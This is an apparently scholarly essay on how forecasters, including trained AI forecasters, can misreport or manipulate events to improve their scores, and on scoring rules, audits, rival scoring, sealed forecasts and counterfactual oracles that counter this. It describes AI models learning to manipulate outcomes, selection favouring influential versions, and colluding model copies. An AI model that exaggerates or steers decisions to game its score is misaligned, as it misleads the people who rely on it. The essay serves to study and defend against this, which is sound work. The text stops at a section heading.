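Publishing a separate forecast for each possible policy, as Boeken and colleagues suggest, creates another opportunity to misreport, because the evaluator can test only the forecast for the policy that is adopted. If traffic on one road is hard to predict, a forecaster can falsely predict a severe jam there, which sends every driver to a more predictable road and leaves the false forecast untested.

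Boeken and colleagues adapt a numerical example from Othman and Sandholm. A decision-maker will choose whichever of two options has the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 50% and 25%. An honest forecaster leads the decision-maker to the first option and has an expected Brier loss of 0.25. If the forecaster instead gives the first option a 20% chance and reports the second honestly, the decision-maker takes the second. This lowers the forecaster's expected loss to 0.1875 but halves the decision-maker's chance of success.

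The forecast for the chosen option can be dishonest too. Suppose honest forecasts lead to an option that is hard to predict, while slightly false ones lead to an easy one. The forecaster then scores better with the false forecasts. Boeken and colleagues prove that this can happen under any ordinary scoring rule that gives a slightly wrong forecast of an easy event a better score than a perfect forecast of a hard one. For example, under the Brier loss, a forecast of 85% for an event with a 90% chance has an expected loss of 0.0925, while a perfect forecast of a coin toss has an expected loss of 0.25.

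### Audits

Chan asks whether the threat of an audit could keep forecasters honest, as when investigators subpoena a financial institution's documents to see whether it misreported a key figure. In his model, an audit is more likely to catch a larger misreport, so the expected fine rises with its size. Let the expected fine be C/2 times the squared misreport. When the event drifts towards the forecast, the best report becomes

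h + a(2h − 1)/(2 − 4a + C)

With an honest forecast h of 0.70 and an influence a of 0.2, the forecaster exaggerates by 6.7 percentage points if there are no audits. Setting the fine coefficient C to 1.2 halves the exaggeration, and setting it to 6.8 reduces it to one point. No finite C eliminates it, because the expected fine for a small enough misreport is less than the forecaster gains from it.

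Chan's other model covers forecasts that undermine themselves, as when a confident election forecast may keep the favourite's supporters at home. Publishing p moves the true probability towards 50% by a fraction 4(p − 0.5)² of the distance. Suppose a candidate would have a 90% chance if nobody published a forecast. Announcing 90% cuts the chance to 64%, whereas a forecast of about 78% remains correct after publication. Without audits, the forecaster minimises its expected Brier loss by reporting about 70%, which leaves the candidate with an 83% chance. The forecaster here understates the favourite's chances because a more confident forecast would make the race closer and harder to predict.

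In this example, the auditor would push the forecaster towards 90%, because Chan defines honesty as reporting the probability that held before publication. That number is badly wrong once voters have seen it. A better audit would compare the forecast with the probability after publication.

Chan also suggests paying a flat fee and relying on the audit alone. Honest reporting is then the forecaster's best strategy in the model, but only because the auditor can detect departures from the true probability. Chan acknowledges that an auditor who knew that probability would have little need for a forecaster. Chan also notes that it is unclear how anyone would fine an algorithm.

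### What AI forecasters learn from past questions

The results so far assume a forecaster that knows its own influence and aims for the best expected score. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes four ways an AI could come to behave this way even if its developers never intended it. The AI might search possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Selection among competing models might favour those that influence events. A model trained on historical questions might behave differently once it detects that people will read its forecasts. Finally, developers might switch to training methods that don't use gradients, which guide the small step-by-step corrections used to train most current models.

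Developers mostly train AI forecasters on questions whose answers are already known. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the model GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 resolved Polymarket events. The model could search only news articles available by each forecast date, and its reward was the negative of its Brier loss. Its loss on later events, summed over all the options in a question, fell from 0.731 to 0.626. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes a similar system trained on more than 2,100 Polymarket questions. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) also hid later information from their model during training, and reduced its Brier loss by 27%.

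When a model is trained on events that have already happened, its forecasts can't affect the outcomes (a = 0), so exaggerating only worsens its expected score.

A model may still learn to exaggerate for a reason unrelated to its influence. Ye and colleagues train with GRPO, a method that has a model answer the same question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides by the spread of the group's scores. Suppose the right answer is 0.70 and the model's reports are scattered closely around it. Small differences between reports change the Brier loss 2.3 times as much when the event fails as when it happens. Dividing by the spread erases that difference, which weakens the penalty for overconfidence. By Ye and colleagues' formula, which applies to large groups, the report that training favors rises from 0.70 to about 0.85, then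 rises further as the model's reports move toward it, so they leave out the division. An evaluator who finds an AI exaggerating should therefore check how its developers trained it before concluding that it is trying to influence events.

On past questions, where a is zero, a model that has learned to report its beliefs gives the same answers as one that has learned to report whatever will score best. Their answers differ only when their forecasts have influence, so a developer can't tell from a perfect record on past questions which kind of model they have.

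### Learning from live results

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on events that had not happened yet. Each evening their system selected about 500 questions due to resolve the next day, such as whether the high temperature in Dallas would fall within a certain range. The model researched each question and made four forecasts. The following evening, the system looked up the outcomes, calculated Brier losses and updated the model. Three small open models generally became more accurate over eight days. Han and colleagues did not test whether the forecasts affected events, and a forecast could not affect some of them, such as the temperature in Dallas.

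If such a system's forecasts did affect events, the effect on training would depend on how the system learned from its scores. One method takes each outcome as given and asks how a slightly different forecast would have scored on it. Averaged over outcomes, the slope of the Brier loss is then 2(p − q), which is zero only when the forecast is correct. The true slope, including the forecast's influence, is

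2(p − q) + a(1 − 2p)

The second term is the reward for making the event more predictable, which this method leaves out. The method would therefore lower a forecast of 0.767 back to 0.70. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, like repeated retraining, the method leads to honest fixed points if the influence is not too strong.

They find the same for "no-regret" learning, which compares a forecaster's reports with the best forecasts for the outcome probabilities those reports produced. The comparison doesn't account for what would have happened if the forecaster had published something else. Under mild conditions, a forecaster does well by this standard only if its average error shrinks towards zero.

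Honest fixed points are not necessarily safe, as the bank-run example showed. A post on the same results, *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, also warns that an AI might manipulate outcomes to find a fixed point at all.

Trial-and-error learning is riskier because a system that publishes 0.70 on some questions and 0.77 on others, then reinforces whichever scores better, will be rewarded for its influence even if it has no model of how that influence works. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that policy-gradient methods, which learn this way, can lead back to the dishonest optimum.

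GRPO is a policy-gradient method, but the way Han and colleagues use it should remove most of the danger, because all four forecasts on a question share one outcome. Suppose there were only two forecasts, 0.77 and 0.70, and publication made the event one percentage point more likely. The expected loss would fall by 0.0054 for the first and 0.0040 for the second. Subtracting the group's average removes the shared benefit and leaves each forecast only 0.0007 from that average. This protection would disappear if each forecast had its own audience and its own outcome, as when a website predicts what each visitor will click on.

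Developers can also reward influence unintentionally when they choose between models. Suppose a company runs several versions of its forecaster in public and keeps the one with the best live score. The most influential version can win even if no training step rewards influence. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied a similar process in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), using simulated systems that recommend content to users. With population-based training, which repeatedly copies the best-performing models in a group, the recommenders changed users' interests earlier, faster and by more. They also changed the user base more for the same level of performance. A remedy that worked in simpler tests did not work well here.

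For public forecasts, this selection would be slow unless the influence was strong. If every question were like the example with a at 0.2, the manipulative version would have an expected advantage of 0.0027 per question. Each version would have to answer about 52,000 separate questions before that advantage was two standard errors above zero. With a at 0.375, the best report is already 1.0, and about 1,500 questions each would be enough. The same calculation applies to companies competing for customers, although customers may choose a forecaster before the difference is statistically significant.

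Hudson ran the most direct experiment on whether a forecasting model can learn to manipulate. A small neural network predicted the results of eight possible actions, and a simulated decision-maker used the predictions to choose among them. Hudson deliberately let the training gradient run through the effect of the predictions on that choice. The network became more accurate about the actions the decision-maker took, but after some early progress it became less accurate across all eight. The decision-maker's results stopped improving, whereas they kept improving with networks trained in a zero-sum competition.

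Hudson then removed the part of the gradient that ran through the decision for networks that had already learned to manipulate, which is much like training them on historical data. This reduced the manipulation, but zero-sum training with two differing predictions reduced it faster and further.

The experiment shows that a network can learn to manipulate when its training rewards manipulation directly, but not that a language model trained on past questions would manipulate once its forecasts had readers. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested this, even with simulated readers.

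## Scoring rules that reward information and not influence

A forecaster can gain from influence over the benchmark price or over the event. The price is easier to deal with. Robin Hanson built the automated market maker described earlier on a rule that pays for each forecast relative to the one before it. Whoever changes the market's probability from m0 to p receives the score of p minus the score of m0 once the outcome y is known. With the Brier loss, the payment is

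(m0 − y)² − (p − y)²

In the main example, a forecaster who knows that q is 0.70 and moves the price from 0.50 to 0.70 expects to earn 0.04. The speed at which traders absorb the forecast doesn't affect this amount, because the formula doesn't use any later price.

Under Hanson's rule, each forecaster gives up the previous forecaster's score, so successive payments cancel and the sponsor pays only the difference between the last forecast's score and the starting price's score. With the Brier loss and a starting price of 0.50, that is never more than 0.25. The cancellation also removes the gain from one of the tricks in the previous section, where a forecaster published 0.611 on Monday and 0.70 on Tuesday. If nobody else trades in between, the forecaster earns exactly as much from those two steps as from a single step to 0.70.

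### Misleading first and correcting later

Someone else usually trades in between. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) examines what a trader should do with two chances to trade. (The paper merges two projects, one of them by Dimitrov and Sami from 2008.) In one example, Alice and Bob each toss a coin in private, and a contract pays out if both coins land heads. Alice trades first, then Bob, then Alice again.

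Suppose the coins are fair, the price starts at 0.25, and the market pays by the log score with b set to $1. If Alice has tails, she knows the contract is worthless. She can push the price to zero at once and earn 29 cents, or she can pretend to have heads by raising the price to 0.50, which costs her 41 cents. If Bob has heads, he will then raise the price further, and Alice can push it to zero at his expense.

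Bob knows she might be bluffing, so he stops at 0.75. Alice's second trade then earns $1.39, but only in the half of cases where Bob has heads, so bluffing also earns 29 cents on average. If those are her only two options, in one equilibrium she bluffs one time in three when she has tails.

Whether a trader gains by bluffing depends on how the traders' information combines. Knowing one coin is of little use without knowing the other. *The Structure of Signals* (2012) explains that whoever trades second in effect sees both signals, so Alice wants Bob to reveal his before she reveals hers. Traders want to trade first, however, when they have separate clues to a fact that is already settled. Chen and colleagues give the example of customers betting on whether a batch of products contains poor materials, each knowing only whether their own item broke. Each clue makes the next one less valuable,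 and in their model the only equilibrium is for everyone to trade honestly at the first opportunity.

Traders who all have the same information race to use it. AI forecasters that read the same news are probably closer to this case than to the coin game, so bluffing may be a minor problem for them. Bluffing is a greater danger when one company has a private poll and another has private data on turnout.

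Chen and colleagues propose shrinking the payment with each trade, so that the i-th trade earns its usual amount multiplied by δ^(i−1), where δ is below 1. With δ at 0.9, Alice's bluffing rate in the coin game falls from 33% to 22%. In longer games between two traders with independent signals, the price approaches the probability that reflects all their information, and the remaining error shrinks exponentially. But the model leaves out news that arrives during trading. In a real market with δ at 0.9, the fiftieth trade would earn 0.6% of its usual amount, even if it was the first to reflect an important announcement.

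Ghoneim and Williamson (2012), in *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, identify three conditions that must hold for traders to be honest in markets of this kind, and consider them hard to satisfy in practice. They also design markets that need none of these conditions. The sponsor's worst-case loss is larger in these markets, and they prove that the increase is the smallest possible.

Even a forecaster who reports only once may have bets elsewhere. Suppose it earns B dollars per unit of Brier edge over m0, and also owns N "Yes" contracts on another exchange, which it will sell after publication. The price there closes a share k of the gap to the forecast. If the forecast doesn't affect the event, the most profitable report satisfies

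p − q = kN/(2B)

With B at $1,000, k at 0.8 and 250 contracts, the forecaster publishes 0.80 when it believes 0.70. This lowers its score by $10 but lets it sell its contracts for $20 more. Doubling B halves the exaggeration. The incentive to exaggerate disappears if the forecaster has to hold the contracts until they settle, because their value then depends on the event, not the price. Chen and colleagues describe the evidence on price manipulation in real and experimental markets as mixed.

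Hanson's rule does not prevent manipulation when traders can affect the outcome. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) analyses a market in which two traders also vote on the outcome. The first trader sets a price that reflects the expected outcome if the second is unlikely to trade, but sets one that lets them split the profit if the second is likely to trade.

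### Comparing the forecast with a fixed reference

Hanson's rule is one case of relative scoring, in which an evaluator subtracts the loss of a reference forecast r from the forecaster's own. The general case shows how much of the incentive to exaggerate remains. The forecaster's expected relative loss is

(p − q)² − (r − q)² = p² − r² − 2q(p − r)

Suppose r is fixed, and q moves by a for each point by which p moves. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2p − 2q − 2a(p − r) = 0, or

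p − q = a(p − r)

Under Hanson's rule, r is m0. Plain Brier scoring corresponds to r = 0.5, because a forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 whatever happens, and subtracting a constant doesn't change incentives.

A better reference reduces the exaggeration because it also benefits when the event becomes more predictable. In the previous section's example, a is 0.2 and a forecast of 0.70 would be correct if published. Under plain Brier scoring, the best report is 0.767. If the evaluator moves r from 0.5 to 0.6, the best report falls to 0.733. If r is 0.70, the forecaster can do no better than to publish 0.70. In general, when h is the forecast that would be correct, the best report for a below one half is

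h + a(h − r)/(1 − 2a)

or 0 or 1 if the formula goes beyond them.

The drawback is that the forecaster exaggerates in proportion to its disagreement with the reference r, and that disagreement is also what the evaluator wants to reward. The forecaster is honest when r is already correct, but then it has nothing to add. The further r is from the truth, the more the forecaster can add and the stronger its incentive to overstate it. Relative scoring therefore works best for small corrections to a reference that is already good.

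The reference also has to stay where it is when the forecast comes out, which rules out m1, the price after publication. If r follows the forecast with pass-through k, the best report satisfies

p − q = a(p − r) + k(r − q)

The extra term rewards the forecaster for leaving the price wrong. In the running example, with m0 at 0.50, k at 0.8 and a at 0.2, the forecaster's best report is about 0.614. With that report, the true probability is about 0.683, so the forecaster understates it by 7 points. With a fixed reference of 0.50, the forecaster would instead overstate it by 5 points. If k were 1, the price would always equal the forecast and every report would score zero.

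### Two forecasters scored against each other

A rival's forecast can serve as the reference if each forecaster commits to a number before seeing the other's. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) already describes betting schemes that pay each participant according to how their score compares with the average, weighted by the size of the bets.

Suppose two forecasters have the same information, and their reports p1 and p2 influence the event by a1 and a2, each below one half. If both choose their best reports, then

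p1 − q = a1(p1 − p2) and p2 − q = a2(p2 − p1)

Subtracting one equation from the other gives p1 − p2 = (a1 + a2)(p1 − p2). Since a1 + a2 is less than 1, the two reports must be equal, and each must then equal q. Both forecasts still affect the event, but the distortion disappears because neither forecaster can make the event easier to predict for itself without making it equally easy for its rival.

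This result can fail when forecasts strongly influence the outcome. In the earlier bank-run example, 10% and 90% are both correct forecasts if published. Suppose two newspapers plan to publish 10%, and depositors believe whichever forecast is more alarming. A newspaper that switches to 90% makes a run 90% likely and beats its rival by 0.64 on average.

Hudson proves a more general result for a different kind of forecast, in which each forecaster predicts what would happen under each option open to a decision-maker. Forecaster i receives

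s(pᵢ) − the average of s(pⱼ) over the other forecasters + c

where s is an ordinary strictly proper score and c is a constant fee. When c is zero, the scores add up to zero. The decision-maker believes the most favourable forecast for each option and takes the option that then looks best. If there are at least two forecasters and all of them know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best option and all the forecasts for that option are honest.

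In the previous section's example, two options have true chances of success of 50% and 25%. A lone forecaster gains by reporting a 20% chance for the better option. But if a rival honestly reports 50%, the decision-maker takes the better option anyway, and the liar scores 0.09 worse than the rival. If both lie, each scores zero, and either can gain 0.09 by telling the truth.

Hudson also proves that any rule with this guarantee must be zero-sum if it is symmetric, meaning that it treats all outcomes, options and forecasters alike. Ordinary competition over accuracy would therefore not be enough, because a company that cares about its absolute accuracy still benefits from a more predictable event, even if its rivals benefit too.

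Some decision-makers would rather average the forecasts than believe the most favourable one. This works with two forecasters, provided the decision-maker's preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition. With three or more it can fail, because one honest forecaster may not move the average enough to change the decision. The decision-maker can solve this problem by ignoring, with a small probability, one forecaster chosen at random.

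In the toy experiments described earlier, zero-sum training helped about as much when Hudson averaged the predictions, replaced the log score with the Brier score, compared more than two predictions, or first trained the networks on historical data. The environment was very simple, with only eight outcomes, whose probabilities came from another randomly generated network.

The theory assumes that rivals know the same things, and Hudson leaves the case of unequal information open. The formula for a fixed reference illustrates the problem. If a forecaster knows that 0.70 would be correct and a less informed rival with no influence publishes 0.60, the first forecaster's best report is 0.733. Training still worked in some experiments where the two competing predictions differed because Hudson switched off random parts of the network. But that is mild disagreement within one model, and a forecaster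 with a private poll would have a much larger advantage.

Forecasters can also profit by colluding, even though the fixed total prevents them from all raising their scores. Suppose two of them own the same contracts elsewhere and both publish 0.80 when the true probability is 0.70. Each scores zero, as if both had been honest, and both sell their contracts at a higher price. If the forecasts don't affect the event, either could publish 0.70 instead and raise its expected score by 0.01. A real competitor might be tempted to do this, but two copies of one company's model would have no such reason to break the agreement. An evaluator should therefore choose rivals with different owners, and preferably different underlying models.

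Zero-sum scoring also means that the evaluator has to pay equally informed forecasters through the fee c, because they all expect a score of zero, however good their forecasts are. They can earn more only by finding out something their rivals don't know, which brings back the incentive to exaggerate.

### Forecasts for each possible response

A forecaster can also publish a separate number for each decision that its forecast might affect, as in the earlier solution to the Covid example. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does something similar when it projects temperatures under several emissions scenarios.

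A single forecaster can still misreport to steer the decision, as in the example with chances of 50% and 25%. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm devised that example using the log score. An honest forecaster has an expected log loss of 0.693, but one that gives the better option a 20% chance gets the other option chosen and lowers its expected loss to 0.562. *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), their paper, proves that if the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule for a single forecaster can guarantee both the best decision and an honest forecast for the chosen option.

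One way to avoid this is to randomise the decision. In *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011), Yiling Chen and three colleagues propose that the decision-maker give every option some chance of being chosen, then divide the forecaster's score by the chance that the chosen option had. Suppose the decision-maker takes the option with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other option 10% of the time. The table shows the forecaster's expected Brier loss.

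| How the evaluator scores | Honest forecasts | Better option given a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| No randomisation | 0.250 | 0.188 |
| Randomised decision, ordinary loss | 0.244 | 0.203 |
| Randomised decision, loss divided by probability | 0.438 | 0.528 |

Randomising the decision isn't enough on its own, because a forecaster can still gain by lying about an option that the decision-maker will take only one time in ten. Dividing the score by the chosen option's probability of being chosen makes each option count equally in the forecaster's expected score, however rarely the decision-maker takes it, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering the decision.

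However, randomising means the decision-maker must sometimes take the worse option. A central bank can't set interest rates by lottery, and few governments would choose a pandemic policy that way. The decision-maker also needs to know the exact probability of choosing each option. If it chooses an option that had a 1% chance, the evaluator multiplies the forecaster's loss by 100, so a few rare decisions can dominate the forecaster's record. Hudson shows that competing forecasters make randomising less harmful, because the decision-maker then needs to randomise only among options it would be willing to take.

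Another solution is to base part of the forecaster's score on the result of the decision. Boeken and colleagues add the decision-maker's utility, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, to Δ times an ordinary score on the same scale. Δ must be smaller than the difference in expected utility between any two options. In the example, success is worth 1 and failure 0, so the difference is 0.25 and Δ could be 0.2. If the ordinary score is one minus the Brier loss, an honest forecaster has an expected score of 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.75, or 0.65, compared with about 0.41 for one that steers the decision towards the worse option.

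This works without randomisation, but the evaluator has to know what the decision-maker wants and how much the options differ. The total score also no longer measures accuracy, because an accurate forecaster for a failing project would score worse than a careless one whose client happened to have good options.

### When the condition is good enough

Conditional forecasts, one for each possible response, are useful only if the response accounts for all of the forecast's influence. Boeken and colleagues formalize this with a causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. If the evaluator knows only the graph, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the condition blocks every path between forecast and outcome. For example, conditioning on the decision blocks every path if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision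 and no hidden cause affects both the decision and the outcome.

A forecast that describes the response only broadly can still influence its details. For example, a forecast of infections "with social distancing" may affect how strictly people keep their distance. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for a separate prediction about each restaurant but not about each dish, so a forecast can still influence what the professor orders. More detailed options reduce this influence, but there may be a huge number of them. Hudson's method has forecasters compare one half of the options with the other, discard the worse half and repeat, so about ten comparisons are enough for 1,000 options.

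Hidden causes are harder to deal with. A regulator may guarantee a bank's debts partly because of a confidential inspection. Banks that receive a guarantee will then be weaker than they look, and how much weaker may depend on the published forecast. The regulator may act on an alarming forecast without any bad news from the inspection, but if it acts despite a reassuring forecast, the inspection probably found severe problems. Boeken and colleagues can allow for shared causes that the forecaster observes and includes in its forecast, but the forecaster doesn't see a confidential inspection.

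The same problem rules out using the price after publication as the condition. A forecaster might publish a table that gives one chance of the event if the price settles at 0.66 and another if it settles at 0.70. Although the price seems to capture how people reacted to the forecast, it also reflects what traders learned from other sources, and that information is the kind of hidden cause that creates the problem.

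Suppose the old price of 0.50 was right, k is 0.8, and the forecast has no effect on the event. An uninformative forecast of 0.70 moves the price to 0.66, but the true chance is still 0.50. With a forecast of 0.50, the price would reach 0.66 only if traders had other news worth 16 points, and the true chance would then be 0.66. The true chance implied by a given price therefore depends on the forecast that was published.

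If traders always corrected for worthless forecasts, events priced at 0.66 would happen 66% of the time whatever the forecaster had published. That would remove the difficulty, but the correct table would then just repeat each price, and the evaluator would learn nothing from it. Conditioning on the price also doesn't correct for the forecast's influence on people who act on it directly, such as voters who see it on television.

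When a forecast moves the price and the price triggers a decision, it is better to make the forecast conditional on the decision. A company could estimate how likely a bank is to fail with a guarantee and without one. The company would still need to be scored by one of the methods above to have an incentive to report both probabilities honestly, and the problem of the confidential inspection would remain.

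### Scoring only the forecaster's error

One part of the expected Brier loss is the event's own uncertainty, which a forecaster can reduce by influencing the event. Boeken and colleagues therefore propose scoring only the other part, the squared error (p − q)², which they call the divergence. In the example with a at 0.2, the divergence is zero for a forecast of 0.70 and 0.0028 for a forecast of 0.767, so exaggerating no longer improves the score.

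Their Theorem 5 shows that whenever a correct forecast exists, a forecaster that minimises the divergence of a strictly proper score will publish a correct one. For conditional forecasts, the guarantee covers only the conditions that can occur after publication. Unlike the conditional approach, minimising divergence doesn't require the evaluator to block every path from forecast to outcome. It can't help with the earlier Covid example, where no single forecast is correct.

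The theorem doesn't determine which correct forecast the forecaster will choose. In the bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all have zero divergence, so the forecaster has no incentive to cause or avoid a run.

The evaluator doesn't know q, so it has to estimate the divergence from outcomes. A single outcome can't separate a bad forecast from bad luck, but two independent outcomes under the same forecast can. The evaluator multiplies the two errors:

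(y1 − p)(y2 − p)

On average this equals (q − p)². For a forecast of 0.70, the product is 0.09 if the event happens both times, −0.21 if it happens once, and 0.49 if it never happens. When the true probability is 0.70, these average exactly zero. With n outcomes, of which a share f are "yes", the general estimate is

(f − p)² − f(1 − f)/(n − 1)

The subtracted term removes the part of the gap that luck alone would produce. For conditional forecasts, the evaluator needs at least two outcomes under each condition that occurs. Boeken and colleagues also give a version for numerical outcomes, which could apply to prices.

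Two outcomes are enough to give the forecaster the right incentive on average, but they measure its honesty poorly. If a forecaster always published 0.767 when the true probability was 0.713, an evaluator would need about 21,000 pairs before the average product was two standard errors above zero. With repeats of a single forecast, the evaluator would need only about 290 before the observed frequency was two standard errors below 0.767.

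A website that predicts clicks can collect that many repeats in an hour by giving the same forecast to many similar visitors, but an election or a bank failure happens only once. Using two contracts on the same election, one on Kalshi and one on Polymarket, doesn't help because both settle the same way. When y1 and y2 are always equal, the product becomes (y − p)², which is the ordinary Brier loss and rewards influence again. Using several banks in the same panic as repeats would cause a milder form of this problem.

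An evaluator could instead pool different questions that received the same forecast, but this measures calibration across questions, not the divergence on any one of them. About 32% of the Polymarket questions that Li and colleagues used to test language models resolved "yes". A forecaster that answered 32% to every question would have a pooled divergence near zero, as would one that knew every answer in advance.

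## Test designs that remain valid after publication

The scoring rules above may require a well-informed rival forecaster, a lottery over decisions or many repeats of the same event. It is often easier to withhold the forecast from anyone who could act on it until the question resolves. The forecaster then has to prove that it made the forecast in time, and the evaluator needs a record of the market price when the forecast was made.

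### Sealed forecasts

The usual proof relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. Anyone who has the text can recompute the code, but it is practically impossible to recover the text from the code, or to find a different text with the same code. The forecaster publishes the code immediately and the forecast later.

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a working system for Polymarket questions. Before a deadline, each AI agent combines its forecasts with a random secret, called a salt, and posts the hash of the result on a public blockchain, which timestamps it. The benchmark price is the midpoint between Polymarket's buying and selling prices at the deadline. The agent then discloses its forecasts and the salt, and a program checks that they reproduce the hash. The system records probabilities in hundredths of a percentage point, so a single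 forecast has only 10,001 possible values. Without a salt, an outsider could hash all of them and see which one matched.

This stops the forecaster from changing its answer later and traders from reacting to the forecast before the evaluator records the price. In the running example, the measured edge stays at 0.04 regardless of the pass-through. But the agents disclose their forecasts after the deadline without waiting for the outcome, so readers could still affect the event. Waiting until the question resolves would prevent that, but the forecaster could then disclose only the forecasts that turned out well. The evaluator can remove the incentive to do so by giving every undisclosed forecast the maximum Brier loss of 1.

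A company can also hide its failures by entering under several identities. Any blockchain address can enter Foresight Arena, without even paying transaction fees. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov say that nobody can report the resulting track record selectively. That is true of a single address, but a company with several can report only its best. With 1,024 addresses, it could submit every combination of answers to ten yes-or-no questions, and one address would have a perfect record. An evaluator should therefore register companies before the first question and count everything they submit.

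A forecaster can also manipulate the price snapshot. Suppose it correctly estimates q at 0.70 and pushes the price from 0.50 down to 0.45 just before the deadline. Its measured edge rises from 0.04 to 0.0625. On an automated market maker with b at 1,000, it would lose about $45 on average by holding the resulting contracts until they settle. If it reverses the trade before anyone else trades, it loses only the fees. Using the average price over the hour before the forecaster starts its research would make this manipulation much more expensive.

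The main drawback of sealing a forecast is that readers may get it too late to use. A forecast that a bank has a 70% chance of failing is useful to depositors and regulators only before the bank fails. A shorter delay helps in some cases. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* says that the institute starts resolving entries and releasing the resolved forecasts after 14 days, and adds new models to the main ranking after 50. Researchers can still use forecasts released on this schedule, but most people with a decision to make need them sooner.

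Forecasts can also be made after the event, using evidence recorded beforehand, so that nobody has acted on them. For *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) queried four commercial search services every two days while 150 questions from Polymarket and Kalshi were open, and stored the results. Once the questions settled, language models read the results in order and made forecasts as if the questions were still open. The protocol allows only models released before the questions opened, so the answers can't be in the training data.

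Recording search results before a question settles is essential. When Tao and colleagues repeated searches after settlement, the results all but revealed the outcome for up to 92% of the questions, despite date filters. Paleka and colleagues found the same weakness in ordinary backtests and consider forecasts on unresolved questions the gold standard.

Replaying stored evidence tests how well a model reads what it is given, but not how well it searches. Changing the search service altered a model's Brier loss by up to 0.043, more than the spread across models. If the forecaster publishes its forecasts, the evaluator would have to strip the stored evidence of any news stories that mention them.

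### How live tournaments hide forecasts

Metaculus hides its Community Prediction mainly to prevent copying. This median, which gives more weight to recent forecasts, is better than most individual forecasters, so copying it would earn a decent score. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* says that many tournament questions therefore begin with a period when nobody can see it. A "spot score" then counts only each forecaster's prediction at one moment, normally when the Community Prediction is revealed.

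Metaculus' bot tournaments have used tight timing from the start. Under the 2024 rules in *Announcing the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, questions stayed open for 24 hours, the Community Prediction was hidden, and only the forecast standing at the close counted. In early 2025, Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark* introduced random opening times and left some questions open for only one or two hours. These changes were meant to keep humans from helping the bots, but they also leave little time for copying. In spring 2026, Metaculus also hid its professional forecasters' answers from the bots.

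These rules protect the human benchmark just as using m0 protects a market benchmark. They don't hide prices on other sites, so a bot that can search the web may still copy Polymarket. They also don't prevent a forecast from affecting the event once people can read it.

Except in spot scoring, Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the question's whole life, including the time when the Community Prediction is visible. It also tracks coverage, which measures how long the forecaster had a forecast in place. To reward independent work, it can make the period when the Community Prediction is hidden count for half or all of a question's coverage. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* used a simpler method, ranking everyone by the forecasts standing on January 17. A single early snapshot takes little work and is hard to contaminate, but it can't measure how well a forecaster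 responds to news.

Anyone who averages scores over time also has to set each day's weight in advance. For example, the question of whether a person will land on the Moon before 2030 can resolve early only as "yes". If scoring stopped at that point, a forecaster could gain by starting near 100% and lowering the forecast later. Metaculus prevents this by giving each day after an early resolution a score of zero.

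### Publishing a random half

A company that wants both readers and a valid test can publish a random half of its forecasts. It makes and hashes all of them before the draw, publishes the selected half immediately, and keeps the rest sealed until their questions resolve.

The sealed half measures skill, because those forecasts can't have moved a price or an event. The difference between the halves measures the effect of publication. Suppose every forecast is 0.70 and every price starts at 0.50. A day later, the average price is 0.66 in the published half and 0.53 in the sealed half, where traders could react only to other news. Publication therefore moved the price by 13 points of the 20-point gap between price and forecast, a pass-through of 0.65. An evaluator with no sealed half would have attributed the full 16-point rise to publication and reported a pass-through of 0.8.

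The same comparison measures publication's effect on events. If events happen 72% of the time in the published half and 70% in the sealed half, publication raised their frequency by 2 points. If readers would otherwise have believed the market price, the forecast moved their beliefs by up to 20 points, so the influence a is about 2/20, or 0.1. For forecasts below the market price, the evaluator reverses the sign of the difference in frequency.

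Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a similar arrangement for a different reason. An oracle, in their sense, is an AI that can only answer questions, and they worried that a very capable one would choose its answers to manipulate its readers. Their "counterfactual oracle" has a small chance of an erasure, in which nobody sees the answer and an automated system scores it once the outcome is known. Its reward is

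R = I × S

where S is a proper score, and I is 1 if there was an erasure and 0 if people read the answer. The oracle can't gain by influencing readers, because it earns nothing when it has any. Its best answer is the probability of the event if nobody reads the forecast. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, a 2019 paper, makes the same point with a diagram of two parallel worlds, where the reward depends only on the one in which nobody reads the answer.

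A counterfactual oracle's answer can be a poor one to publish. In the earlier traffic example, the oracle would forecast 90%, but only a forecast of 60% stays correct after publication.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's own experiment shows the same gap. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, whose profits depended partly on the published prediction. A company that would have made 6 with no forecast made 7.8 after a forecast of 6, whereas a forecast of 10.5 would have been correct. The network's error fell to zero only on predictions that nobody read. Scoring only the sealed half therefore gives a forecaster the right incentive, but if its influence is strong, whoever publishes its forecasts should first correct them for that influence.

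*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that erases forecasts only in the AI's internal model of the world. Readers see every forecast, but the evaluator has no real sealed forecasts to score and has to trust the AI's model of what would have happened if no one had read them.

### Spillovers, leaks and guessing the draw

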